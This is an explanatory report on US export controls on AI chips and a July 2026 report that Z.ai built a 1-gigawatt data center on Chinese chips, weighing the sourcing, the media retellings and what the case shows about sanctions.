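# Z.ai's 1-Gigawatt Data Center on Chinese Chips and What It Shows About US Export Controls

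## What do US export controls restrict, and why is Z.ai subject to them?

US export controls on artificial intelligence require a government licence to supply China with advanced chips, the machines that make them, or certain related services. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. They began in 2019 with measures against one company, Huawei, and expanded to all of China in October 2022. They apply to Z.ai, a Beijing developer of large language models formerly called Zhipu, because it is a Chinese company, and since January 2025 it has also been listed by name. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had finished a data center with 1 gigawatt of power capacity and only Chinese-made chips. The report started a debate about whether the controls still hold Chinese AI back.

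### Chips, memory and data centers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. It does thousands of simple multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. Nvidia, a US company, designs the most widely used accelerators, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative. People in the field call the capacity these chips provide "compute".

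Developers train a model by running text through it, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters), repeating this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips compute an answer to each request and the parameters stay fixed. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a Barclays forecast that inference would make up 70 percent of demand for AI compute by 2026.

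Both stages need many chips wired together. A large model's parameters don't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them across several chips, which must exchange intermediate results. Training adds more traffic because thousands of chips each work on a different batch of text and must combine their corrections to the model before the next step. Processors sit idle when slow links delay this data, which is why the first US chip rules restricted chips based on the speed of those links (interconnect bandwidth) as well as processing power.

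Inference is easier to divide because an operator can run many separate copies of a model, but more users require more copies. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, halted new sign-ups after its app took off in January 2025. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing capacity is a far more likely cause. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that the compute used for leading training runs has also grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

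High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory stacked in layers and placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. A model's parameters have to move from memory to the processor again and again as it writes its answer, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. A finished accelerator contains both processor and memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, joins two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) with HBM in a single package. Shortages of dies or memory and failures in joining them all limit the number of working chips.

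Builders describe a data center by its power, because electricity and cooling cap the number of chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figure may refer to the whole site or only to its IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment itself, excluding cooling and other losses. It also leaves open how much computing the chips do with that electricity. For that, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022:

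H100e = number of chips × (rated performance of one chip ÷ rated performance of one H100)

Nvidia sold a weakened chip, the H20, in China. According to McGuire, Nvidia's H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. The H200 is essentially an H100 with better memory, so 60,000 H20s amount to fewer than 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

The unit is based on rated performance, but real workloads achieve only a share of that, known as their utilisation. The Ascend 910C's rated performance approaches the H100's. According to CSIS, however, DeepSeek reportedly tested the 910C, got about 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference, and found it unattractive for training.

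### How the controls accumulated

US export controls have five targets: named companies, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers, chipmaking equipment, finished chips, and memory. The government added these controls over about six years, often because the existing ones didn't block everything they were meant to.

In 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the government can list an organisation only if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Suppliers need a licence to deal with a listed organisation.

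Huawei could still design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced the response in May 2020, a rule covering chips that are the direct product of certain US software and technology, even when a foreign company manufactures them. In August the Commerce Department tightened that rule and listed another 38 Huawei affiliates. The restrictions reached TSMC, where Huawei had planned to produce a 7-nanometre AI chip that same year. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means denser circuits.)

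The first Trump administration also kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. These machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had reportedly ordered one in April 2018, and years later it was still making chips at 7 nanometres.

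The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to the whole country. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists licence requirements for advanced chips, for computers containing them and for items going into Chinese supercomputers. The same package restricted supplies to any factory in China that makes

- processors with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below,
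- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or less, or
- flash storage chips with 128 layers or more.

Applications to supply a Chinese-owned factory of this kind faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would refuse them by default. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips.

The ban on finished chips had a loophole because it covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. Nvidia slowed the A100's interconnect by blowing tiny electrical fuses in the finished chip, left its processing power unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800. Making the H800, a version of the H100, took only minor re-engineering.

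Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not issue a fix until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over those twelve months, including sales of some chips with little use in AI.

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023) describes the changes BIS made on 17 October 2023 to close loopholes in its earlier chip controls. BIS dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is processing power relative to the chip's area. The density limit stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the performance limit. BIS also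 extended the licence requirement to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is located, so it now covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including some made by foreign companies. BIS called HBM critical to both training and inference at scale. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also announced controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, as well as 140 additions to the Entity List. The plan had leaked to the press in August, and industry sources told CSIS that by then or soon after, Huawei had bought enough HBM for at least a year of production.

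The restriction on foreign factories had failed more seriously. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei, through orders placed by shell companies. BusinessWorld reported that a chip in a Huawei Ascend 910B system matched one that the Chinese designer Sophgo had ordered from TSMC.

On 15 January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and shifted the burden of proof onto manufacturers. Factories and packaging firms now need a licence to export certain advanced chips. They don't need one if an approved designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit, or if an eligible manufacturer or packager verifies its transistor count.

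### Z.ai and the Entity List

Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It develops the GLM (General Language Model) family of models, many of which anyone can download and run. US regulations use its legal name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and give Zhipu AI as an alias.

BIS added the company and nine related firms to the Entity List, effective 16 January 2025. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), these firms advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, which runs against US national security and foreign policy. The notice cites no project, contract or military customer, so an outsider cannot check the finding. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote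 and removes them only by unanimous vote.

Z.ai objected that the decision had no factual basis. In a statement published in translation by Geopolitechs, the company added that the listing would not materially affect its business because it already had the core technology for large models from end to end. That may well be true of its software and research, but the claim does not address where the company would get its chips.

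The country-wide rules had already prevented Z.ai from legally obtaining Nvidia's best chips. The listing extended the restriction to every item subject to US export regulations, however ordinary, again with a presumption that license applications will be denied. It does not stop Z.ai from buying chips that a Chinese company makes in China, since no export takes place.

BIS has nonetheless warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese product. In May 2025 guidance, summarised in the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, it said that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably developed or produced in violation of US controls, and that anyone using them therefore risked breaking US law. The warning presumably matters more to companies that could lose US business than to one already on the list.

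Chinese companies could also get around the restrictions by renting chips. McGuire noted that, as of December 2025, US controls let them rent American chips through the cloud but not own and operate them.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported a 25 percent surcharge on the sales and a promise that shipments would go only to "approved customers". The H200 was the strongest AI chip the United States had ever cleared for China, though Fortune (2025) noted that it was not Nvidia's most advanced product. Whether the United States should sell it to China is still disputed.

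In January 2026, BIS formally replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sales must not delay orders from US customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

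Little of this helps Z.ai. The rule leaves restrictions on particular buyers in place, so the company's Entity List status still restricts direct sales to it. A Chinese firm that obtains H200s must also screen its remote users and exclude parties barred under part 744 of the export regulations, which contains the Entity List. Nvidia could seek a licence to supply Alibaba, but Alibaba would have to prevent Z.ai from using the chips.

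### What officials said the controls were for

Officials have given several purposes over the years, and a policy can succeed at one while failing at another.

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022). By this standard, the policy can succeed even if Chinese capacity grows every year, as long as American capacity grows faster. Feith (2026) was still arguing along these lines before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, saying compute was likely the decisive factor in AI because larger models, more experiments and wider deployment all depend on it.

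In its 2022 and 2023 announcements, BIS put military uses first, citing weapons, faster battlefield decisions and signals intelligence. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who led BIS at the time, said his goal was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. Outsiders can hardly judge whether the controls have achieved this, because the Chinese military does not publish how much compute it has or what it does with it.

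BIS stated its aims most explicitly in the December 2024 package. Its two primary objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's development of its own chip industry. A very large data center running on Chinese chips would be evidence against the policy's success on the second objective, whatever it meant for the first. Neither objective requires stopping Chinese labs from building at scale. CSIS, which supports the controls, wrote that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts to smuggle chips and to build an alternative to Nvidia.

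The emphasis changed with the H200 rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, said that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule still refers to maintaining US technological superiority, and its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. This limit is much looser than Sullivan's, under which every H200 shipped to China reduces the US lead.

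## What was reported about the data center, and how much of it is confirmed?

Almost all public information about the data center comes from one Bloomberg story, published on 20 July 2026, which cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*, and did not immediately respond to the South China Morning Post the next day. Later company statements make parts of the story more plausible, but none mentions the site.

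### What Bloomberg's source claimed

The fullest retellings are Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* and, in Chinese, *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the broadcaster Phoenix. Bloomberg's source said that Z.ai had finished building a 1-gigawatt data center containing only Chinese-made chips and had begun "partially operating" it to develop its GLM models. The source added that Z.ai had built or operated several computing clusters with more than 10,000 chips each.

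The data center could be both "finished" and "partially operating" if the building, power and cooling are ready but chips are still arriving. Tom's Hardware considered this likely because China can build a gigawatt facility much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. The source gave no figure for how much of the site is running, so it could be a single hall or most of it.

The 1-gigawatt figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean the site's total power or only its IT power, which runs the computing equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a directory of large AI data centers, puts total power 20 to 50 percent above IT power, so a site with 1 gigawatt of total power might have roughly 670 to 830 megawatts of IT power. The figure could also be a planned maximum. Only two sites in Epoch's directory, both in the United States, exceed 1,000 megawatts of IT power. On any of these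 readings, Z.ai's site at full capacity would rank somewhere between third and fifth in the world.

The claim about Chinese chips is the most plausible. Z.ai can't legally buy Nvidia's best products, and Mo and Chen reported in *Zhipu accelerates pivot to domestic chips amid AI boom in China* that its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said on 31 March that the company was speeding up its move to domestic chips to meet demand. Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, also described a shortage of computing power since February 2026 in its 2025 results and promised to do more to adapt its models to domestic chips. But Bloomberg's source did not name a supplier, and "Chinese-made" could include Ascend chips with dies from TSMC.

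According to 凤凰网科技, the source described the clusters as something Z.ai has as a company and did not place them at the gigawatt site. They could be in other buildings, and "operates" could include rented hardware. A few of them would fill only a small part of the site anyway. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that about 113,000 Ascend chips are running at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, lists 170 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, ten thousand such chips would need about 15 megawatts, so a gigawatt site has room for dozens of clusters that size.

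The source also did not disclose the location, the cost or the construction timeline, and neither retelling gives a number of installed chips.

The missing cost matters because Z.ai probably could not have paid for a full gigawatt. Epoch puts the capital cost of Horinger's 170 megawatts at $6.4 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Z.ai raised about $555 million when it listed in January and more in a later share sale, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was only 954 million yuan (about $140 million). Either most of the chips were not there in July, or someone else owns much of the facility. Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*, an automated summary of the company's results, puts its capital spending for all of 2025 at 74.7 million yuan, down 84 percent because it changed how it procures computing power. That would fit a company that mostly rents, although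 the figure predates most of the money it has raised.

### How the claim changed as it spread

Other outlets dropped the qualifications within a day. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) credited Bloomberg but did not mention the unnamed source, and stated as fact that the data center was complete. Hsiao's *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* (2026) included "reportedly" in the headline but not in the first sentence.

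TechNode changed "built or operates" to "operates", and The Next Web changed it to "now runs" and added that none of the chips in the clusters were Nvidia's. In the Phoenix version, the source's claim about using only Chinese chips referred to the data center, and the source did not specify whose chips were in the clusters. The Next Web noted that Z.ai had not confirmed the chip details, and a few lines later called the site "a working, gigawatt-scale data centre".

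Tom's Hardware openly inferred that Huawei was the likely supplier, because Z.ai had purportedly trained GLM-5.2, its June model, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The website Noqta (2026) then stated as fact that the whole facility ran on Ascend chips and on MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning software. Unlike earlier reporting, it also placed the clusters inside the facility, and it called the scale "confirmed through reporting from sources close to the company". Noqta was repeating an anonymous claim, not confirming it, and acknowledged in the same sentence that Z.ai had not commented.

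Huawei may well be the main supplier, but some signs suggest that Z.ai uses several. In August the Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily wrote that chips serving another Z.ai model might come from Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads, according to 钛媒体's *10万张国产卡支持海外最火模型“牛来*. Z.ai also bought XCore Sigma, whose software helps run models on chips from different makers.

A retelling by the Chinese financial site CFi (中财网), *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), made a smaller claim. It said that Z.ai "plans" to use only domestic chips at the site and had installed at least 10,000 so far. If that were right, the site would have been running at 1 or 2 percent of its capacity. But CFi gave no source for the number, which matches the reported size of each cluster so closely that CFi seems more likely to have garbled its summary.

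There may have been a second line of sourcing. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, cited "people familiar with the matter" and "interviewees" in the South China Morning Post without naming Bloomberg. Two Chinese reports on the morning of 21 July did not credit Bloomberg either:

- 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购* carried a brief from STAR Market Daily that cited people familiar with the matter.
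- 澎湃新闻's *盘中涨超20%！智谱落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心，完成收购中科加禾* (2026), from the Shanghai outlet known in English as The Paper, said only that its reporter had learned of the project.

The reports in The Paper and STAR Market Daily are nearly word for word the same. Both include the comment that the data center supplies computing power and the XCore Sigma purchase helps Z.ai use it, but The Paper attributed it to "analysts" and STAR Market Daily to "people familiar with the matter". Most likely both outlets worked from one briefing, perhaps from someone close to the company. That would make the story more credible, since an insider would have been willing to share it with several newsrooms, but the two reports would not independently confirm each other.

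The Chinese reports are also vaguer about whether the data center is complete. Both use the verb 落地, which means putting a project into effect, but not necessarily finishing it. The Paper describes Z.ai in its opening sentence as starting to build this kind of infrastructure.

### The market reaction

Z.ai's shares closed up 37 percent on 21 July at HK$1,219 (US$155), according to Chang, after falling more than 40 percent in a week. Other outlets gave different figures because they wrote at different times of day. 第一财经's *智谱午后涨超30%* (2026) reported a rise of over 30 percent soon after 1 p.m., and The Standard's *Zhipu AIs stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese chip powered data center* reported a peak rise of more than 40 percent.

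At the close, the shares were still at least about 18 percent below their level a week earlier. Some of the rise may have been a rebound, and some may have come from the XCore Sigma purchase, which Z.ai completed the same day. The price shows that investors took the news seriously, but they had no more evidence about the site than anyone else.

### What has come out since July

*10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.ai confirmed on 27 August that 100,000 Chinese chips were carrying all the online traffic of its new model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The July story included no chip count confirmed by the company. However, the August figure covers inference, while Bloomberg's source had described a site for developing models.

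证券时报's *智谱GLM：AI在十万卡国产集群上自建推理系统 两周推理吞吐大幅提升* reported on 17 September that Z.ai's engineers had used a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Z.ai may not own all of them, since the same outlet had earlier reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, was supplying computing power for GLM-5.3-Flash. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts. Even if all of the cluster's chips were at the gigawatt site, they would use less than a quarter of its capacity.

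On Z.ai's 31 August earnings call, board secretary Xiao Lei said the company gets its computing power from its own clusters, rentals and purchased services. *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (东方财富网, 2026) also reports that he warned against simply adding up chips and said Z.ai cares more about how many are installed, can be scheduled reliably and keep running. The same caution applies to a figure in gigawatts. Neither this article nor *智谱业绩会：相较收入增速，收入构成，下一代基座模型已在推进* (李, 2026) mentions a gigawatt site.

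In September Z.ai raised about $5 billion. About 60 percent of the net proceeds will go to its next models and to infrastructure for training and inference, according to 雷峰网's *在 AI「囤粮潮」里，拆解智谱 50 亿美元的「技术账本」*. On 16 September the company told investors that the supply of computing power was no longer the main short-term limit on its revenue growth. 快科技's *智谱率先确认国产AI不再饱受算力困扰* (2026) attributes this to the new funding. Neither article mentions a new data center.

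Z.ai also said on that call that, as a rule of thumb, 30 billion yuan buys about 100,000 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is a million billion operations per second), and that it would reserve 40 percent of this for training and research. At Horinger's cost per megawatt, 30 billion yuan would equip about 120 megawatts, so the example Z.ai gave investors was far smaller than a gigawatt.

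A company that had just brought a gigawatt data center into service would normally want to tell its investors. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the site was contributing little by September. Z.ai may also have kept quiet because of the US warning about Ascend chips.

### Does Epoch AI's survey include the site?

Satellite images could settle some of this without Z.ai's help, because a large data center needs a lot of visible cooling equipment. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye described searching for AI data centers across China's major hubs, then reviewing the top contenders more closely. They called Horinger probably one of the largest in the country by computing capacity. Only two others, VNET Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei Wuhu, seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. They did not name a Z.ai site among the leading candidates.

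This is fairly good evidence against a gigawatt site running near full capacity. Such a site would have at least four times the IT power now in use at Horinger, and a search of the main hubs should have found it. It is much weaker evidence against the site's existence. Epoch ranked the candidates by computing capacity, so a huge building with few chips would rank below Horinger, and the search may have missed a site outside the main hubs.

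Z.ai could also be a tenant. Epoch's directory lists sites under the owner of the chips or the operator, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to serve many users. The reported site could be part of one of the three sites they named, although nothing published links Z.ai to any of them. In that case, the gigawatt would almost certainly be planned capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger, for example, to reach only 351 megawatts of IT power in early 2028.

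| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Established | Z.ai says that 100,000 domestic chips serve one of its models, and that it uses both its own and rented computing power. |
| Reported by one unnamed source, with possible support from a second line of sourcing | Z.ai finished a 1-gigawatt data center with only Chinese-made chips and switched part of it on. It has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. |
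| Inferred | Huawei supplied at least some of the chips. The site was running far below 1 gigawatt in the months after the report. |
| Unknown | Location, owner, chip maker, number of chips installed, cost, construction timeline, and whether the gigawatt means IT power or the whole site. |

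## What did commentators conclude about US sanctions?

Technology journalists were the first to comment on the sanctions, within hours of the Bloomberg story. The strongest claim was a headline on the Russian technology site iXBT on the evening of 20 July, which declared that US sanctions no longer hinder the scaling of model training. The article was more cautious, saying that the data center would be among the clearest examples of Chinese developers getting around US chip limits if the information was confirmed. It also said the main question so far had been whether Chinese chips can train the most complex models, but it cited no training run that would answer it.

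iXBT listed one source, The Next Web, which was itself retelling Bloomberg. The Next Web called the site "a real answer" to the question of whether Chinese chips can handle frontier training. A few paragraphs later it wrote that "the real test" would be Z.ai's next model and how it compares with American ones. The second statement is the better one, because a building can't show how well its chips train a model. The Next Web also warned that linking thousands of chips into a stable system is hard, but still concluded that the site "changes the debate about how far export controls can hold".

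Noqta's *China's Z.ai Powers Up 1GW AI Data Center* (2026) went further two days later. It called Z.ai the first frontier lab to train at this scale without Nvidia hardware and described this as "a direct consequence" of export controls imposed in January 2025. The US added Z.ai to its Entity List that month, but its country-wide chip controls were already more than two years old.

Other accounts made more modest claims. 凤凰网科技 described the data center as an important step toward replacing the Nvidia chips that China can't freely buy. Chang treated it mainly as a business matter and expected the site and the XCore Sigma purchase to ease Z.ai's shortage of computing power. On X, some users argued that independence from Nvidia mattered more than Z.ai's next model, and another guessed that the building was mostly empty.

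Luke James made the main case for caution in Tom's Hardware on 21 July. He doubted that China could fill the building quickly and argued that a gigawatt of Chinese chips does less training than a gigawatt of Nvidia's.

### Is an empty building plausible?

Chinese builders have outpaced demand for data centers before. According to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute, they had completed 633 large data centers by 2024 under a national programme to spread computing across the country, and reports of overcapacity soon followed.

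National vacancy rates are a poor guide to whether a new AI site will fill. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found high data center vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this to the industry's history of building for many small customers, before AI companies began wanting whole campuses. They write that export restrictions constrain the supply of chips, but that operators have still built and filled AI data centers remarkably fast.

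A partly filled site is more plausible than a full one. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit to Galaxy, a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts of IT power. Its builders had delivered the first 120 megawatts within a year, and the rest was still under construction in September. A headline writer could fairly call Galaxy an 800-megawatt campus, although only 15 percent of that capacity existed. Z.ai's case is different because Bloomberg's source said the site was finished, though only partly in operation.

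### Why policy analysts said so little

Hardly any policy analysts seem to have written about the site itself. They had little information about it, and most published conclusions come from journalists and social media users reacting to the same few facts.

Analysts had debated a similar case the year before. After DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply, many commentators argued that US export controls had failed and that developers don't need huge numbers of advanced American chips. In written testimony to the House science committee in 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS saw some merit in parts of the first argument but rejected the second.

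Commentators have used both DeepSeek and Z.ai's data center to argue that US export controls failed, but for nearly opposite reasons. They took DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese labs could manage with little compute, and Z.ai as evidence that they could get plenty of it. If labs really didn't need huge numbers of chips, a gigawatt data center would be a waste of money. Someone can still hold that the controls have failed, but can't simply count the two cases as combined support.

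### Three claims that commentators run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. Each claim depends on different facts, very few of which the July report supports.

| Claim | What has to be true | What the July report supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs can now scale up training without Nvidia. | Enough Chinese chips are installed, thousands of them can work on one model for weeks, Z.ai uses them for training, and more chips keep arriving. | Some Chinese chips are running at the site, which is meant for developing models. |
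| Chinese labs can match US labs in scale. | The site is full, a gigawatt of Chinese chips computes about as much as a gigawatt of American ones, and US labs don't pull further ahead. | The site has a power capacity of 1 gigawatt. |
| The sanctions caused the Chinese build-up. | Without them, Z.ai would have bought Nvidia chips, and neither Beijing's policy nor rising demand would have led to as many Chinese ones. | Nothing directly. |

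If Z.ai did train GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, then Chinese chips can train a strong model, whether or not the gigawatt data center exists. The data center would matter for whether Z.ai can train much larger models the same way.

The source's wording is also unclear on this point. 凤凰网科技 wrote that the site is meant to help Z.ai develop GLM. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware wrote that it was for training, and Chang wrote that it would train models and also serve them to users. "Developing" could mean training a new model from scratch, running small experiments, or adjusting an existing model.

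Chinese labs may well be able to scale up training on their own chips, but the best-documented use of such chips at Z.ai is inference. Z.ai uses the 100,000 chips it confirmed in August for this purpose.

The claim that Chinese labs can match American ones is the weakest of the three. It is based on the site's electricity use, but Chinese chips do less computing per watt. It also generalizes from one site to a whole industry. Everlyn and colleagues put US data center capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China's at over 24 gigawatts, counting data centers of every kind. One more gigawatt would add about 4 percent to China's total. Even these figures probably overstate China's relative computing capacity, because they ignore the difference in chips.

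US export controls explain much of why Z.ai uses Chinese chips, since it can't legally buy Nvidia's best products. Rising demand explains only why it needed more chips.

The controls are only one possible reason Chinese factories can supply so many chips. Beijing has its own reasons to support a domestic chip industry. According to Tom's Hardware, it is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centers over five years, with at least 80 percent of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers. The plan could be a response to the controls, a continuation of older industrial policy, or both. Noqta assumes the first when it writes "direct consequence," but gives no argument for it.

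None of the claims implies another. Chinese labs could train good models without Nvidia and still have far less compute than American labs. The sanctions could also have caused the build-up but kept it smaller than it would otherwise have been, encouraging a Chinese chip industry while holding Chinese AI back.

### Four yardsticks for the controls

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the controls work, because they expect the controls to achieve different things. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) described the Biden administration's January 2025 worldwide chip rule, which the Trump administration later rescinded, as an attempt to "wholly restrict" China's access to advanced compute while preserving the US lead in AI. Those goals are separate, because a country can lose access to the best foreign chips and still catch up using its own, or keep some access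 and still fall behind.

The strictest test is whether the controls block large-scale training altogether. It is the only test on which the data center could show that the controls plainly failed. If Z.ai trains large models there on Chinese chips, the controls have not stopped such training. The size of the site hardly matters, since one cluster of 10,000 chips that trained a large model would be enough. But US officials have rarely claimed that the controls could stop all such training, so failure on this test is weak evidence about whether the controls achieved what officials wanted.

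Judging whether the controls limit China's total compute would require evidence covering every Chinese company. A Huawei chip that goes to Z.ai can't go to Alibaba or DeepSeek, so putting many chips in one building doesn't raise the national total. The site would count against the controls only if it showed that China makes or obtains more chips than outsiders think.

A full site might not fit within existing estimates. At Epoch AI's estimated ratio of chips to power for Horinger, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 665,000 Ascend chips. That is roughly four fifths of the 812,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. A site running at a tenth of a gigawatt would fit easily. The baseline is also uncertain, because Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

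The July report doesn't give the building's cost or construction time, so it offers almost no evidence on whether US sanctions raise costs and cause delays. If the halls are finished and waiting for chips, as Tom's Hardware suspected, the site is an example of such a delay.

Other evidence suggests that sanctions do burden Chinese labs. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, described the shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The labs still want more high-end chips, and one effect of the shortage is that engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware. The report's Chinese contacts requested removal from the Entity List more often than any other goodwill gesture. They presented it as highly symbolic for Beijing, so the request doesn't prove that the listing does much practical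 harm, but it counts against the idea that sanctions have stopped mattering.

**Preserving a lead over time** is close to the aim Jake Sullivan set in 2022. Whether the US is keeping its lead depends on how fast both countries are advancing, which can't be determined from one data center in one month. McGuire applied a version of this test in December 2025, comparing the chips that Huawei and Nvidia had announced and how many each could make. He concluded that Huawei was not becoming a serious rival. Someone who accepts that comparison could learn that Z.ai's site was completely full and still think the controls were working, provided that Nvidia's chips and output had improved faster. The same lead would be less reassuring to someone who thinks a fixed amount of compute is enough for a dangerous military system.

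iXBT's headline is defensible only if the controls were meant to prevent large-scale training and there is evidence of such training, which the July report didn't provide. Tom's Hardware's reply is mostly about total compute, so the two positions could both be right.

### What would Z.ai have built with Nvidia chips?

How much the controls hindered Z.ai depends on what it would have built if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Nobody has published an estimate of that, and it isn't obvious that Z.ai would have built a bigger data center.

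Forkast, a news site, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, often gives $50 billion as the cost of a 1-gigawatt data center with cutting-edge chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, a company with $5 billion, about what Z.ai raised in September, could equip roughly 130 megawatts with Huawei's chips or 100 megawatts with Nvidia's.

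The Chinese site would be about 30 percent larger, but it would still provide less computing if Nvidia's chips did more than about 1.3 times as much work per watt. In that case, Z.ai could have had more compute in a smaller building if it had been free to buy from Nvidia. Some of the gigawatt that impressed commentators may be extra electricity that less efficient chips need.

The calculation is rough because Huang's figure is a general benchmark, and he sells the chips. His figure also probably reflects American construction costs, while Galaxy's builders completed their first phase at a fifth of US costs, according to Tan and colleagues. The same money would therefore buy more than 100 megawatts of Nvidia capacity in China, which strengthens the point about compute but narrows the difference in size.

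If Z.ai had faced no restrictions, it might also have built no data center and rented Nvidia chips in China or abroad instead. Everlyn and colleagues write that China's largest cloud and internet companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers. Alternatively, Z.ai could have started building years earlier and reached a gigawatt sooner.

Another problem is deciding which restrictions to assume were absent. The H200 episode suggests that lifting US controls in early 2026 might not have changed much, at least at first. According to the newsletter AI Central, Washington required the H200s it approved to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to overseas operations. The chips got stuck at customs. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Z.ai's place on the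 Entity List was a separate obstacle, but even companies not on the list couldn't get the chips in any quantity.

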